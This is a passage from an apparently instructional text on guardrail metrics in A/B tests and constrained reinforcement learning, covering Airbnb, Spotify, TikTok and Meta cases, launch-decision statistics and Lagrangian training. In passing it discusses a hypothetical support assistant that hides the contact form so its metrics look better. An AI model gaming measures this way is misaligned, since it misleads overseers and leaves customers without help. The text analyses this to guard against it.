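Analysts can reduce the number of users a test needs by using each person's behaviour before the test to remove some of the variation between people. Rydberg says that CUPED, a common method of this kind, can halve that number. With the same number of users, the margin can instead be about 30% tighter, but the support company would still have too few users for a margin of 0.1 points.

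### Airbnb's escalation rules

At Airbnb, a test that breaks a guardrail goes to a review by the teams it affects. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), which summarises an article co-written by the Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three rules:

- The impact rule escalates a test if a metric falls by more than a threshold, t.
- The power rule requires the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, to be below a set fraction of t, such as 0.8 × t.
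- The significant-harm rule escalates any statistically significant fall, however small. Airbnb can apply it to especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

Suppose t is 0.5% and the standard error is 0.4%, the largest the power rule allows in this example. The impact rule would then escalate about 11% of changes with no real effect on the metric, half of those that really lower it by 0.5%, and 89% of those that lower it by 1%. If Airbnb required a standard error of 0.2%, the rule would escalate fewer than 1% of changes with no real effect and more than 99% of those that lower the metric by 1%, but each test would need four times as many users.

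A test on a small share of users would take longer to satisfy the power rule, so Airbnb can raise t for such tests. With a quarter of the users, the standard error doubles, and t must rise from 0.5% to 1% for the test to finish in the same time. A 1% fall among those users lowers the company's total by about 0.25% if the change never reaches anyone else, but by the full 1% if Airbnb later gives it to everyone. A higher threshold is therefore much easier to justify for a feature that few people use than for a small trial of a feature that everybody will get.

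According to InfoQ, the system escalated about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them after review. The other 20 or so went ahead, so these guardrails prompt a discussion, and people make the final decision. Reviewers can spot a false alarm like the one about MSN's load time, but the protection depends on who is in the review and how badly they want the launch.

### Small losses that add up

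Each launch can stay within its margin while the product gets worse over time. Suppose the margin is 0.5% and a company launches 20 changes that each lower the metric by 0.4%. The metric ends up at 0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.923 of its starting value, a loss of about 7.7%.

Products that run many experiments have many chances to accumulate small losses. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen in one year. If 50 of them had led to launches that each lowered the same guardrail metric by 0.2%, that metric would have fallen by 9.5% in total. Small random effects in both directions would mostly cancel out. Losses build up when most changes have effects in the same direction, as when each new feature makes a page slightly slower or draws a little attention away from another part of the app.

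Adding up the results of individual tests can badly understate the total loss. Suppose each of these changes really lowers the metric by 0.4%, the standard error is also 0.4%, and the company launches any change with a measured fall of less than 0.5%. About 60% of the changes would pass, and because these are the ones whose measurements happened to look good, their average measured loss would be only 0.14%. Over 20 such launches, the measured losses would add up to about 3%, while the true loss would be 7.7%.

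A long-running holdout group avoids this bias. The company withholds all new launches from a random set of users, perhaps 5%, for several months, then compares them with everyone else. The combined loss of 7.7% is about 19 times as large as the loss from one launch, so the company needs only about 1/370 as many users to detect it. The comparison does not show which launches caused the loss, and engineers have to keep the old version working in the meantime.

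Holdouts can also harm the people in them. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes a holdout for a single change TikTok made in 2021 to stop its feed from flooding users with harmful content. TikTok kept 10% of US users on the old version for up to a year to measure whether the safer feed reduced engagement. According to a confidential TikTok document, the group included a 16-year-old whose feed showed him a stream of content about suicide and self-harm, and who died by suicide in February 2022. The document recommended cutting such groups to under 1% of users and such tests to seven days.

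Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that New York's attorney general has added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. The company says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods, and it denies that its tests make the platform less safe for the users involved. A company can exempt safety fixes from its holdouts, but it can then no longer cleanly measure what those fixes do.

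A company can also limit the total loss and divide it among launches. If it will accept a 2% fall over 20 launches, each launch gets a margin of about 0.1%. Because this is a fifth of a 0.5% margin, each test needs 25 times as many users. A holdout is more practical for most companies.

### Guardrails protect what the company chose to measure

A guardrail can protect revenue as well as users. A November 2025 Reuters article, part of the prize-winning work on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes internal Meta documents. According to one from February 2025, during the first half of that year the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The limit covered revenue lost from blocking scams and from blocking legitimate adverts by mistake. The manager overseeing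 the work told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

According to another document, Meta earned an estimated $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk. The allowance was about 4% of that. Meta's spokesman said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some of the reporting fits his account. Meta estimated that scams, illegal gambling and banned goods had brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, and it aimed to cut that share to 7.3% within the following year. It is hard to see how it could have done that under a strict cap of 0.15%. But even under a flexible guardrail, the safety team has to justify the revenue its work costs, while nobody has to justify earning revenue from scams.

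This happens because guardrails compare a change with the existing product, including its faults. If the support assistant already pesters people, a guardrail on the "solved" share would count against a version that stops. So before choosing a guardrail, a team should ask how much of the metric's current level it wants to keep.

### Spotify's guardrails on its own learning rate

Spotify has also proposed guardrails for a measure of its own teams' work, the share of experiments that produce "learning". This share averages 64% and ranges from 16% to 76% across teams. A valid experiment counts if it finds an improvement without harm, detects a harmful effect, or shows no effect despite having enough users to detect one on every metric.

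A team could raise its learning rate without learning more by claiming to care only about large effects. If it changes the smallest effect it wants to detect from 1% to 2%, it needs only a quarter of the users, and many inconclusive tests become "no effect" results that count as learning. Spotify gives this example and proposes watching three other quantities:

- **Precision**, meaning how small an effect the tests can reliably measure. This would expose the trick directly.
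- **The number of completed experiments**, which would fall if teams ran only a few large, safe tests.
- **The win rate**, the share of tests that find an improvement. This would fall if teams tested poor ideas whose harm was easy to detect.

A team could still drop a local guardrail that needs a lot of data, since a test with fewer metrics is more likely to have enough users for all of them. Spotify's compulsory global guardrails limit this. Spotify presents the three checks as a proposal and gives no results for them. It also says it has mostly used the learning rate to find problems and has not set teams a target for it, which gives them less reason to game it.

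## Deciding whether to launch: one test, several metrics

A margin protects a product only if the company refuses to launch without evidence that the harm is smaller than the margin. Many companies instead launch a change if its test found no significant harm. That can be very weak evidence, as in the MSN test, which could detect only large changes.

### No sign of harm, or evidence that harm is small

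Suppose three tests of the support assistant each measure a rise in repeat contacts of 0.4 percentage points from a base of 10%, and the company's margin is one percentage point. Analysts express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals below leave a 5% chance of error at each end.

| Customers per group | Interval for the true rise | Significant harm? | Harm shown to be under 1 point? |
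|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1.2 to 2.0 points | no | no |
| 20,000 | −0.1 to 0.9 points | no | yes |
| 200,000 | 0.2 to 0.6 points | yes | yes |

A company that launches whenever the interval includes zero would launch after the smallest test, even though the true rise could be two points. It would refuse after the largest test, which shows that the rise is almost certainly no more than 0.6 points. Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta (2026) criticise the rule for this reason in *Neutral Is Not Free*. They are mainly concerned with code migrations, software upgrades and other changes that nobody expects to improve any metric. They write that most testing platforms still judge such changes by whether the interval includes zero.

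The usual remedy is a non-inferiority test, which lets a change through only if the whole interval lies on the safe side of the margin. Alcain and colleagues find that teams often give up on these tests because small margins need so many users. They propose calculating the expected loss instead, which is the chance that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does:

expected loss = s × φ(m ÷ s) − m × Φ(−m ÷ s)

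Here m is the measured effect, with harm counted as negative, and s is its standard error. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula assumes that every size of effect was equally plausible before the test.

For the three tests in the table, the expected loss is 0.61, 0.41 and 0.40 points, so a company that blocked any change with an expected loss above 0.5 points would block only the first. If the tests had measured no change, the expected loss would be 0.38, 0.12 and 0.04 points. A small test is therefore harder to pass than a large one with the same result.

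The argument for the method so far rests more on its logic than on test results. Alcain and colleagues compared its decisions with an expert committee's on 17 experiments. With a threshold of 1%, it matched all 17, but the researchers had chosen that threshold using the same experiments. When they left out each experiment in turn, it matched all 14 launches and two of the three refusals. Calculating only the probability of harm did equally well, because the experiments all had similar standard errors.

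### Superiority, non-inferiority and deterioration tests

Each statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that analysts reject only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. In the table, δ is the true effect of the change, signed so that a positive value is always an improvement, and M is the non-inferiority margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | A significant result is evidence that |
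|---|---|---|
| Superiority | δ ≤ 0 | δ > 0: the metric improved |
| Non-inferiority | δ ≤ −M | δ > −M: any harm is smaller than the margin |
| Deterioration, or inferiority | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0: the metric got worse |

The null hypothesis determines what happens when an experiment has too little data to reject it. In a deterioration test, the null hypothesis is that the change is harmless, so a very small experiment will usually let the change through. The same experiment will usually block the change under a non-inferiority test, because the null hypothesis is then that the change does at least as much harm as the margin allows.

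Deterioration tests are easier to start with, because the team does not have to choose a margin or recruit extra users. Schultzberg says that new teams at Spotify commonly begin with deterioration tests on their guardrails, and that almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year. He considers deterioration tests, though weaker, much better than having no guardrails.

### Spotify's launch rule

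Spotify's testing platform uses all three tests to recommend whether to launch. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule. A team should launch only if:

- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior;
- no success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse;
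- every quality check passes.

In their example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcast listening. The platform also monitors the share of users whose app crashes. This metric has no margin, but it must not get significantly worse. The quality checks test for a sample ratio mismatch and for whether the groups already differed before anyone saw the change.

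Schultzberg and colleagues use success metrics where others use an OEC. They point out that a good OEC requires long research and broad agreement within the company, and that a large company's business may be too varied for a single one. Their rule doesn't require choosing weights, but it gives a useless change several chances to look like a success.

### Why the two kinds of error need different corrections

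A launch rule produces a false positive when it approves a change that does not help, and a false negative when it rejects one that does. Its power is the probability that it approves a change that helps.

If a company tests one success metric at a 5% false-positive rate, a change that does nothing will look like an improvement 5% of the time. With two independent success metrics, the chance that at least one appears to improve by luck is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Dividing the error rate between them, so that each is tested at 2.5%, brings this back to just under 5%. This is called a Bonferroni correction. A company with a single OEC doesn't need one because it has only one success metric.

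Guardrails are different because a change must pass every one of them. A change that lowers one guardrail metric by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing that guardrail by luck, so its chance of being launched is at most 5%. Extra guardrails can only reduce that chance, so the company can test each one at the full 5%.

Many analysts nevertheless divide by the total number of metrics. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails. These analysts would test each metric at about 0.4%, when 2.5% for the success metrics would be enough. Wrongly passing a guardrail can do damage even if a success metric has really improved, although Schultzberg argues that it does not, because launching is then the correct decision. A new version of the assistant could really solve more problems and also really increase complaints. Guardrails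 exist for exactly that case, and the 5% limit on the guardrail test itself protects customers.

Abandoning a test early is an exception. If a team stops whenever any metric looks worse, each metric adds another chance of a false alarm, so Schultzberg recommends correcting for multiple comparisons across all of them.

The main drawback of adding guardrails is lost power. Suppose each guardrail test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change. If the metrics are independent, a harmless change passes all of its tests only 41% of the time with four guardrails (0.8⁴), and less than 11% of the time with ten. Most good changes would then fail at least one test, even though each test looks adequate by itself.

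Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the false-negative rate among the conditions that a change must meet. There is one condition for each guardrail, plus one for improving at least one success metric. With S success metrics, G guardrails, an overall false-positive rate of α and an overall false-negative rate of β, the settings are:

false-positive rate for each success metric = α ÷ S

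false-positive rate for each guardrail = α

power of every test = 1 − β ÷ (G + 1)

### An example with two success metrics and four guardrails

Suppose the support company wants a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power for its launch decision, and uses two success metrics and four guardrails, the median counts Schultzberg found in 1,296 Spotify experiments. The company tests each success metric at 2.5% and each guardrail at 5%. It designs every test for 96% power, because 1 − 0.20 ÷ 5 = 0.96.

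The number of users follows from:

users per group = 2 × variance × (a + b)² ÷ d²

For a success metric, d is the smallest improvement worth detecting, and for a guardrail it is the margin. The other two numbers come from the bell curve: a is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate and 1.960 for 2.5%, while b is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.751 for 96%. For a guardrail, the correction therefore raises (a + b)² from 6.18 to 11.53, which means about 1.9 times as many users. With invented rates and margins, the plan looks like this:

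| Metric | Usual rate | Improvement to detect, or margin | Customers per group, uncorrected | Customers per group, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "solved" (success) | 60% | 2 points | 7,400 | 16,500 |
| Finished without a human agent (success) | 50% | 2 points | 7,700 | 17,200 |
| Writing again (guardrail) | 10% | 1 point | 11,100 | 20,800 |
| Switching the assistant off (guardrail) | 5% | 0.75 points | 10,400 | 19,500 |
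| Phoning instead (guardrail) | 2% | 0.5 points | 9,700 | 18,100 |
| Formal complaints (guardrail) | 0.5% | 0.25 points | 9,800 | 18,400 |

The uncorrected figure for repeat contacts is lower than the rule of thumb's 14,400 for the same margin because the rule of thumb allows a false-positive rate of only 2.5% in each direction. Spotify's platform is also stricter than the 2024 paper in that Spotify documents a two-sided test for success metrics, which looks for changes in either direction and would need about 16% more customers here.

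All six metrics come from the same test, so its size is set by the metric that needs the most customers, which is repeat contacts at 20,800 per group. With 20,000 customers a week, the test takes just over two weeks instead of just over one. If only one success metric really improves, all the metrics are independent and the test has exactly 96% power on each, the change would launch at least 81.5% of the time (0.96⁵). Without the correction, this minimum would be 33% (0.8⁵).

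The number of users a test needs grows slowly with the number of guardrails. Ten guardrails would need about 2.3 times as many users as an uncorrected test, and twenty about 2.6 times as many. Halving a margin, by comparison, quadruples the number needed. A company that is short of users will usually reduce that number more by reconsidering its tightest margin than by dropping a guardrail.

The 96% applies only if the change has no effect on the guardrails. With 20,800 customers per group, the "clearer answers" version would pass the one-point margin only about half the time.

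### When a change is within its margin but significantly worse

The full rule also includes deterioration tests and quality checks, each of which can block a good change by a false alarm. Schultzberg and colleagues set a total false-alarm rate for these, α₋, and divide it equally among them. They then make up for the extra risk by designing the other tests for slightly more power:

false-negative rate for each test = (β − α₋) ÷ ((1 − α₋) × (G + 1))

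Their proof derives this version, although the printed proposition has α in place of α₋. If the support company monitors its six metrics and the crash rate, and runs one quality check, it has eight such tests. With α₋ at 1%, each has a false-alarm rate of 0.125%, and the power required of the other tests rises from 96% to 96.2%. According to Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, an adjustment this small can be left out in practice. But α₋ must stay below β, because if false alarms alone block 20% of good changes, no number of users will bring the power up to 80%.

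The platform tests guardrails for deterioration as well as non-inferiority, and the two results can conflict. With enough users, a metric can be significantly worse and still be well within its margin, as in the test with 200,000 customers per group. Schultzberg and colleagues see the deterioration test as protection against margins that teams set too wide.

The deterioration test also makes the tolerated harm depend on the number of customers tested. With 20,800 customers per group, it would flag the half-point rise from the clearer answers about 9% of the time, and with 200,000, about 99% of the time. The company agreed in advance to accept a rise of up to a point, yet the rule would almost always reject this version in the larger test because the rise was measured more precisely. Alcain and colleagues object to the rule based on zero for the same reason.

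Spotify lets people decide what to do when the main metric improves but a guardrail gets worse. Rydberg calls this a judgement call and advises asking how large the decline is, whether it lasts and whether the guardrail really matters to users. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar role for people in an industrial recommender system that AI agents improve. An agent decides whether to keep, extend or discard each test, but a change that triggers a guardrail goes to human review instead of being rejected automatically.

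### How the rule performed in simulations

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated tests with five success metrics, five guardrails, two other monitored metrics and two quality checks, repeating each setting 100,000 times. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 80%. A "good" change improved every success metric by the planned amount and did not affect the guardrails, while a "useless" change had no effect on any metric. The table shows how often the full rule led to a launch for each kind of change, with and without corrections.

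| Metrics that move together | Good change, uncorrected | Good change, corrected | Useless change, uncorrected | Useless change, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 85.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| All | 61.8% | 95.2% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Guardrails only | 61.6% | 95.2% | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| Success metrics only | 21.3% | 84.2% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The corrections make the most difference for good changes. The rule launched 21% to 62% of good changes without them and 84% to 95% with them. Correcting only for false positives was not enough, as the rule then launched 27% to 76% of good changes.

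Even without corrections, useless changes did not pass very often, partly because the guardrails were underpowered and blocked most changes, including good ones. When the metrics were independent, about 23% of useless changes appeared to improve at least one success metric by chance, but the guardrails then blocked most of these. When the guardrails were correlated, they were more likely to all pass at once, and the false-positive rate rose to 11.3%.

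These are extreme cases, with correlations of either 0 or 0.99. Schultzberg found that metrics in the same test typically had a correlation close to zero in Spotify's real experiments, so the first row is probably the closest to practice. In that row, the corrections more than triple the chance of launching a good change.

### What happened to Spotify's experiments

Spotify reported in 2025 that, in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, the win rate was about 12% and the learning rate about 64%. Some of the tested changes, such as infrastructure work, were not meant to produce a win. Spotify also thinks years of improvement have made its app easier to damage than to improve.

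In the 1,296 experiments that Schultzberg analysed, 23.1% of comparisons led to a launch recommendation. This figure is not comparable with the 12%, because the sample included rollouts, in which a team already plans to launch and only checks the guardrails.

When the win rate is low, false positives make up a larger share of launches than a 5% error rate suggests. Suppose that 90 of every 100 changes do nothing and 10 help. A rule with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power would launch 4.5 of the useless changes and 8 of the good ones, so 36% of its launches would be useless. The true share at Spotify may well be lower, since the corrected rule launched fewer than 5% of useless changes in every simulation. Schultzberg cites an analysis by Berman and Van den Bulte of nearly 5,000 effects measured on Optimizely, another testing platform. They estimated that 18% to 25% of discoveries were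 false.

Spotify reports that its teams roll back 42% of experiments, but its accounts differ on what that figure includes. In a July 2026 article, Rydberg wrote both that teams roll back these experiments after guardrail metrics detect harm and that the changes "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered". Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* also includes experiments in which the success metric didn't improve. But Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, from May 2026, attributes the whole 42% to preventing harm to secondary metrics such as session length, crash rates and retention.

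Under the broader description, some of the 42% failed to help, and a company with no guardrails might have dropped those changes too. Spotify has not published a breakdown. Even if guardrails caused only half of the rollbacks, they would have stopped about one experiment in five.

That would still be strong evidence that guardrails catch accidental harm. These changes had passed internal review, and someone at Spotify had expected each to improve the product. According to Spotify's *What is an Inferiority Test?*, many of the problems were in startup time, crash rates and streaming quality. These measures are independent evidence, as page load time was in Bing's test of ad links.

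None of these figures measures gaming. If repeat contacts were the only guardrail, the version of the assistant that hides the contact form would be significantly better on the success metric, significantly non-inferior on the guardrail and not significantly worse on any metric. Spotify's rule would therefore recommend launching this version, which would count towards the win rate. A larger test would only make the recommendation more certain, because the measurements are correct but the company misinterprets them.

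The error rates also hold only for a single planned test of one change. Alcain and colleagues warn about teams that keep revising a change until one version passes its guardrails by luck. If every version does as much harm as the margin allows, each has a 5% chance of passing a given guardrail, and the chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts passes it is slightly over 50%.

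## Training a policy under limits: constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning may go through thousands of slightly different policies before anyone runs an A/B test on one of them, so a launch rule comes too late to guide training. Constrained reinforcement learning applies the limit during training. Its mathematics also shows when limiting a metric leads to the same behaviour as giving it a weight in the score.

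### The parts of the model

In a Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs and limits on them. The notation below closely follows *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017).

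| Symbol | Name | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| s | State | The conversation so far |
| a | Action | The next message |
| P(s′; s, a) | Transition probability | The chance that message a in conversation s leads to conversation s′ |
| μ(s) | Starting distribution | How often each kind of opening question arrives |
| R(s, a) | Reward | Points for a "solved" mark |
| C(s, a) | Cost | 1 for a complaint, otherwise 0 |
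| d | Limit | The highest total cost allowed on average |
| γ | Discount | A number below 1 that makes later steps count for less |
| π(a; s) | Policy | The probability of sending message a in conversation s |

A policy's total reward and total cost are averages over everything that might happen:

J_R(π) = average of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

J_C(π) = average of (C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …)

The task is to find the policy with the highest J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. If there are several costs, each has its own limit.

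With γ at 0.99, a complaint 100 steps from now counts 0.37 times as much as one today. A steady 0.04 complaints per step gives a discounted total of 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 4. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ converts it to an average per step, which is easier to read.

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. Each step is a new conversation, and the assistant replies in one of two styles. Style A answers the question and stops. It earns a reward of 1.0 and causes 0.02 complaints per conversation. Style B also presses the customer to confirm that the answer worked, which earns 1.6 and causes 0.10 complaints. The company's limit is 0.04. If the assistant uses B in a share q of conversations, then:

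reward = 1 + 0.6q

complaints = 0.02 + 0.08q

The limit caps q at 0.25, so the best policy chooses B with probability 0.25 and earns 1.15.

### A linear programme over how often things happen

With many states, the reward is a complicated function of the policy. The chance of reaching the fourth message of a conversation depends on the product of the probabilities of the first three, so changing one choice alters the value of all the others. A search that makes small improvements could stop at a policy that isn't the best one.

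The problem becomes simple if the unknowns are frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the share of all steps, with later steps discounted, in which state s occurs and the policy chooses action a. Researchers call these shares the occupancy measure. The problem is then to maximise

Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to three conditions:

- Σ x(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d, which is the limit expressed per step.
- For every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s; s′, a′). The time spent in a state must match the rate at which conversations start there or arrive from elsewhere.
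- No x(s, a) is negative.

The reward and the conditions are all weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. Any local maximum is also the best solution overall, because mixing two sets of frequencies that meet the conditions gives a third that also meets them, with the corresponding mixture of rewards. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s. In the two-style example, the second condition only requires the shares of A and B to add up to 1.

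The best policy may have to randomise. If the assistant had to pick one style and keep to it, only A would meet the limit, and the company would lose 0.15 of reward per conversation. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that checking whether any policy without randomness meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow. It adds that randomness is hard to defend to customers who ask why they got a particular treatment. But with n limits, some best policy randomises in at most n states, so an assistant with one limit and 1,000 kinds of question needs to randomise on at most one of them.

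The linear programme has one unknown for every state-action pair and requires the transition probabilities. Solving it is practical for a small queueing problem. But a 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible forms, so nobody can list the states of a chat, and training has to use samples.

### Putting a price on the limit

The usual approach replaces the limit with a price. The Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit, and the Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, sets the size of the penalty:

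L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

We can imagine an opponent who sees the policy and picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of L the opponent can reach is the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

Training is easier if λ comes first, because for a fixed λ the problem is an ordinary one with reward R − λC. In the example:

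L = 1 + 0.6q − λ(0.08q − 0.02)

When λ is below 7.5, always using B maximizes L, giving 1.6 − 0.06λ. When λ is above 7.5, always using A maximizes L, giving 1 + 0.02λ. This maximum is lowest at λ = 7.5, where it equals 1.15, the reward of the best policy within the limit.

For many optimisation problems, choosing the multiplier first gives a value higher than any policy can achieve within the limits, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for a CMDP if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* had earlier shown the same for linear programmes of this kind under suitable conditions. In the example, style A stays strictly within the limit. If the limit were 0.01,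 no policy would do so, and the multiplier would rise for ever.

The result also depends on the transition probabilities being fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a nonzero duality gap, in which the probabilities are known only to within a range and the policy has to do well in the worst case.

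The multiplier, 7.5, is the rate at which the reward rises as the limit is loosened. If the company loosens the limit from 0.04 to 0.05, the assistant can use B in 37.5% of conversations and earn 1.225, which is a gain of 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.075.

### How an OEC's weights relate to a guardrail's limits

Since the right price is 7.5, it seems that the company could drop the limit and put a weight of 7.5 on complaints in its OEC. The scores, reward minus weight times complaints, show what would happen:

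| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Best choice | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.852 | 0.860 | B always | 0.10 |
| 7.5 | 0.850 | 0.850 | any mixture | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| 7.6 | 0.848 | 0.840 | A always | 0.02 |

No fixed weight makes using B a quarter of the time the only best policy. At a weight of 7.5, that policy ties with all the others, including one that breaks the limit by as much as possible. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight is enough.

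Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case with several states in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. With any unequal weights, the robot stays in one region permanently or neglects both. With equal weights, every way of moving around scores the same. They do not consider the task contrived and expect such cases to be common.

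The failure is often small, though. Suppose the assistant learns a style C that earns 1.3 with 0.04 complaints. With any weight between 5 and 15, the assistant now always chooses C, which is also the best policy under the limit. The more options a system has, the more closely some fixed weight can usually match a given limit. If the best policy needs to randomise on only one of 1,000 kinds of question, getting that one wrong will rarely matter much.

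The larger difference is that when circumstances change, a fixed weight lets the number of complaints change, while a limit holds that number steady by adjusting the penalty per complaint. If the pressing in style B becomes more effective and B earns 2.2, a weight of 8 gives B a score of 1.40 against 0.84 for A, and complaints rise to 0.10. With the limit, the assistant still uses B a quarter of the time, and the multiplier doubles to 15.

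A company can use the multiplier to check its guardrails against its OEC. A multiplier of 7.5 means that the policy loses 7.5 points of reward for each complaint the limit prevents. If the company thinks a complaint does 3 points of damage, the limit is too strict, and if it thinks a complaint does 20, the limit is too loose. A weight makes sense when the company can estimate the damage, as Amazon did for unsubscriptions, but a limit is easier to set when the company can only say how much harm it would accept. Paternain and colleagues prove that weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs, but add that specifying the limits is often much simpler.

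Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With the first two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations met both and still did well at reaching the goal, but when the third was added, none of the 343 combinations did so. Stating the requirements as frequency limits avoided this search, because a designer can choose the frequencies directly.

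A penalty weight that works in one task may fail in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest weight that let a system keep at least 75% of its unpenalised reward. Among the values tested, that weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in another two.

### Adjusting the policy and the price in turn

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so training adjusts it. Each round has two steps:

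1. Improve the policy, using R − λC as the reward.
2. Measure the cost and set the new λ to λ + η(J_C − d), or to zero if that is negative.

Here η is a step size. The multiplier on complaints rises while complaints exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price.

In the example, let η be 50 and suppose that the policy switches fully to the better style each round:

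| Round | Multiplier | Style | Complaints | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 0.10 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | B | 0.10 | +3 |
| 3 | 6 | B | 0.10 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | A | 0.02 | −1 |
| 5 | 8 | A | 0.02 | −1 |
| 6 | 7 | B | 0.10 | +3 |
| 7 | 10 | A | 0.02 | −1 |
| 8 | 9 | A | 0.02 | −1 |
| 9 | 8 | A | 0.02 | −1 |
| 10 | 7 | B | 0.10 | +3 |

From round 6, the pattern repeats every four rounds, with B once and A three times. Over each cycle, complaints average exactly 0.04 and the reward averages exactly 1.15, but no single round produces the best policy. Stopping after round 9 gives an assistant whose reward is too low, and stopping after round 10 gives one with two and a half times the permitted complaints.

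Many of the guarantees for this method apply only to the average of all the policies in a training run, not to the last one, which is normally the one a company deploys. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with a neural network trained to make a simulated walker move while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looked smooth when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

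Averaging the policies would solve this in theory, but averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not produce a network that behaves like their average. A company could store every network and pick one at random for each conversation, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical. They propose training a single policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. The support assistant would switch to style A whenever recent complaints had used up the allowance. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a system meets its limits over the long run, although it may exceed them at any given moment.

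Another remedy changes the size of the steps. Moskovitz and colleagues replace each gradient, the direction and strength of the next update, with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Suppose complaints were 0.06 over the limit last round and are 0.03 over it now. The adjusted value is 2 × 0.03 − 0.06 = 0, so the multiplier stops rising before it overshoots. They prove that the last policy converges in the linear-programme form of the problem if both the policy and the multiplier use adjusted gradients. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Other work on the last policy includes *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

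Most published methods update the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues for the reverse. In its simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, much like the example above, the policy kept swinging between its extremes when the multiplier was slow. When the multiplier was fast and the policy slow, the policy settled at the right mixture, though slowly and with some oscillation. The post could not cite a complete proof for the fast multiplier. Proofs for the slow multiplier usually assume that the best policy changes smoothly as the multiplier changes, but in the example above it jumps from B to A at 7.5.

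### Three early algorithms for neural networks

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, was the first general method to offer a guarantee about every policy produced during training. At each update, it uses data from the current policy to predict how small changes would affect reward and cost. It then takes the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If the policy is over the limit and no such change exists, CPO makes an update solely to reduce cost. It recalculates the multiplier at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in the policy.

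The predictions can be wrong, so the guarantee includes an allowance for error:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²
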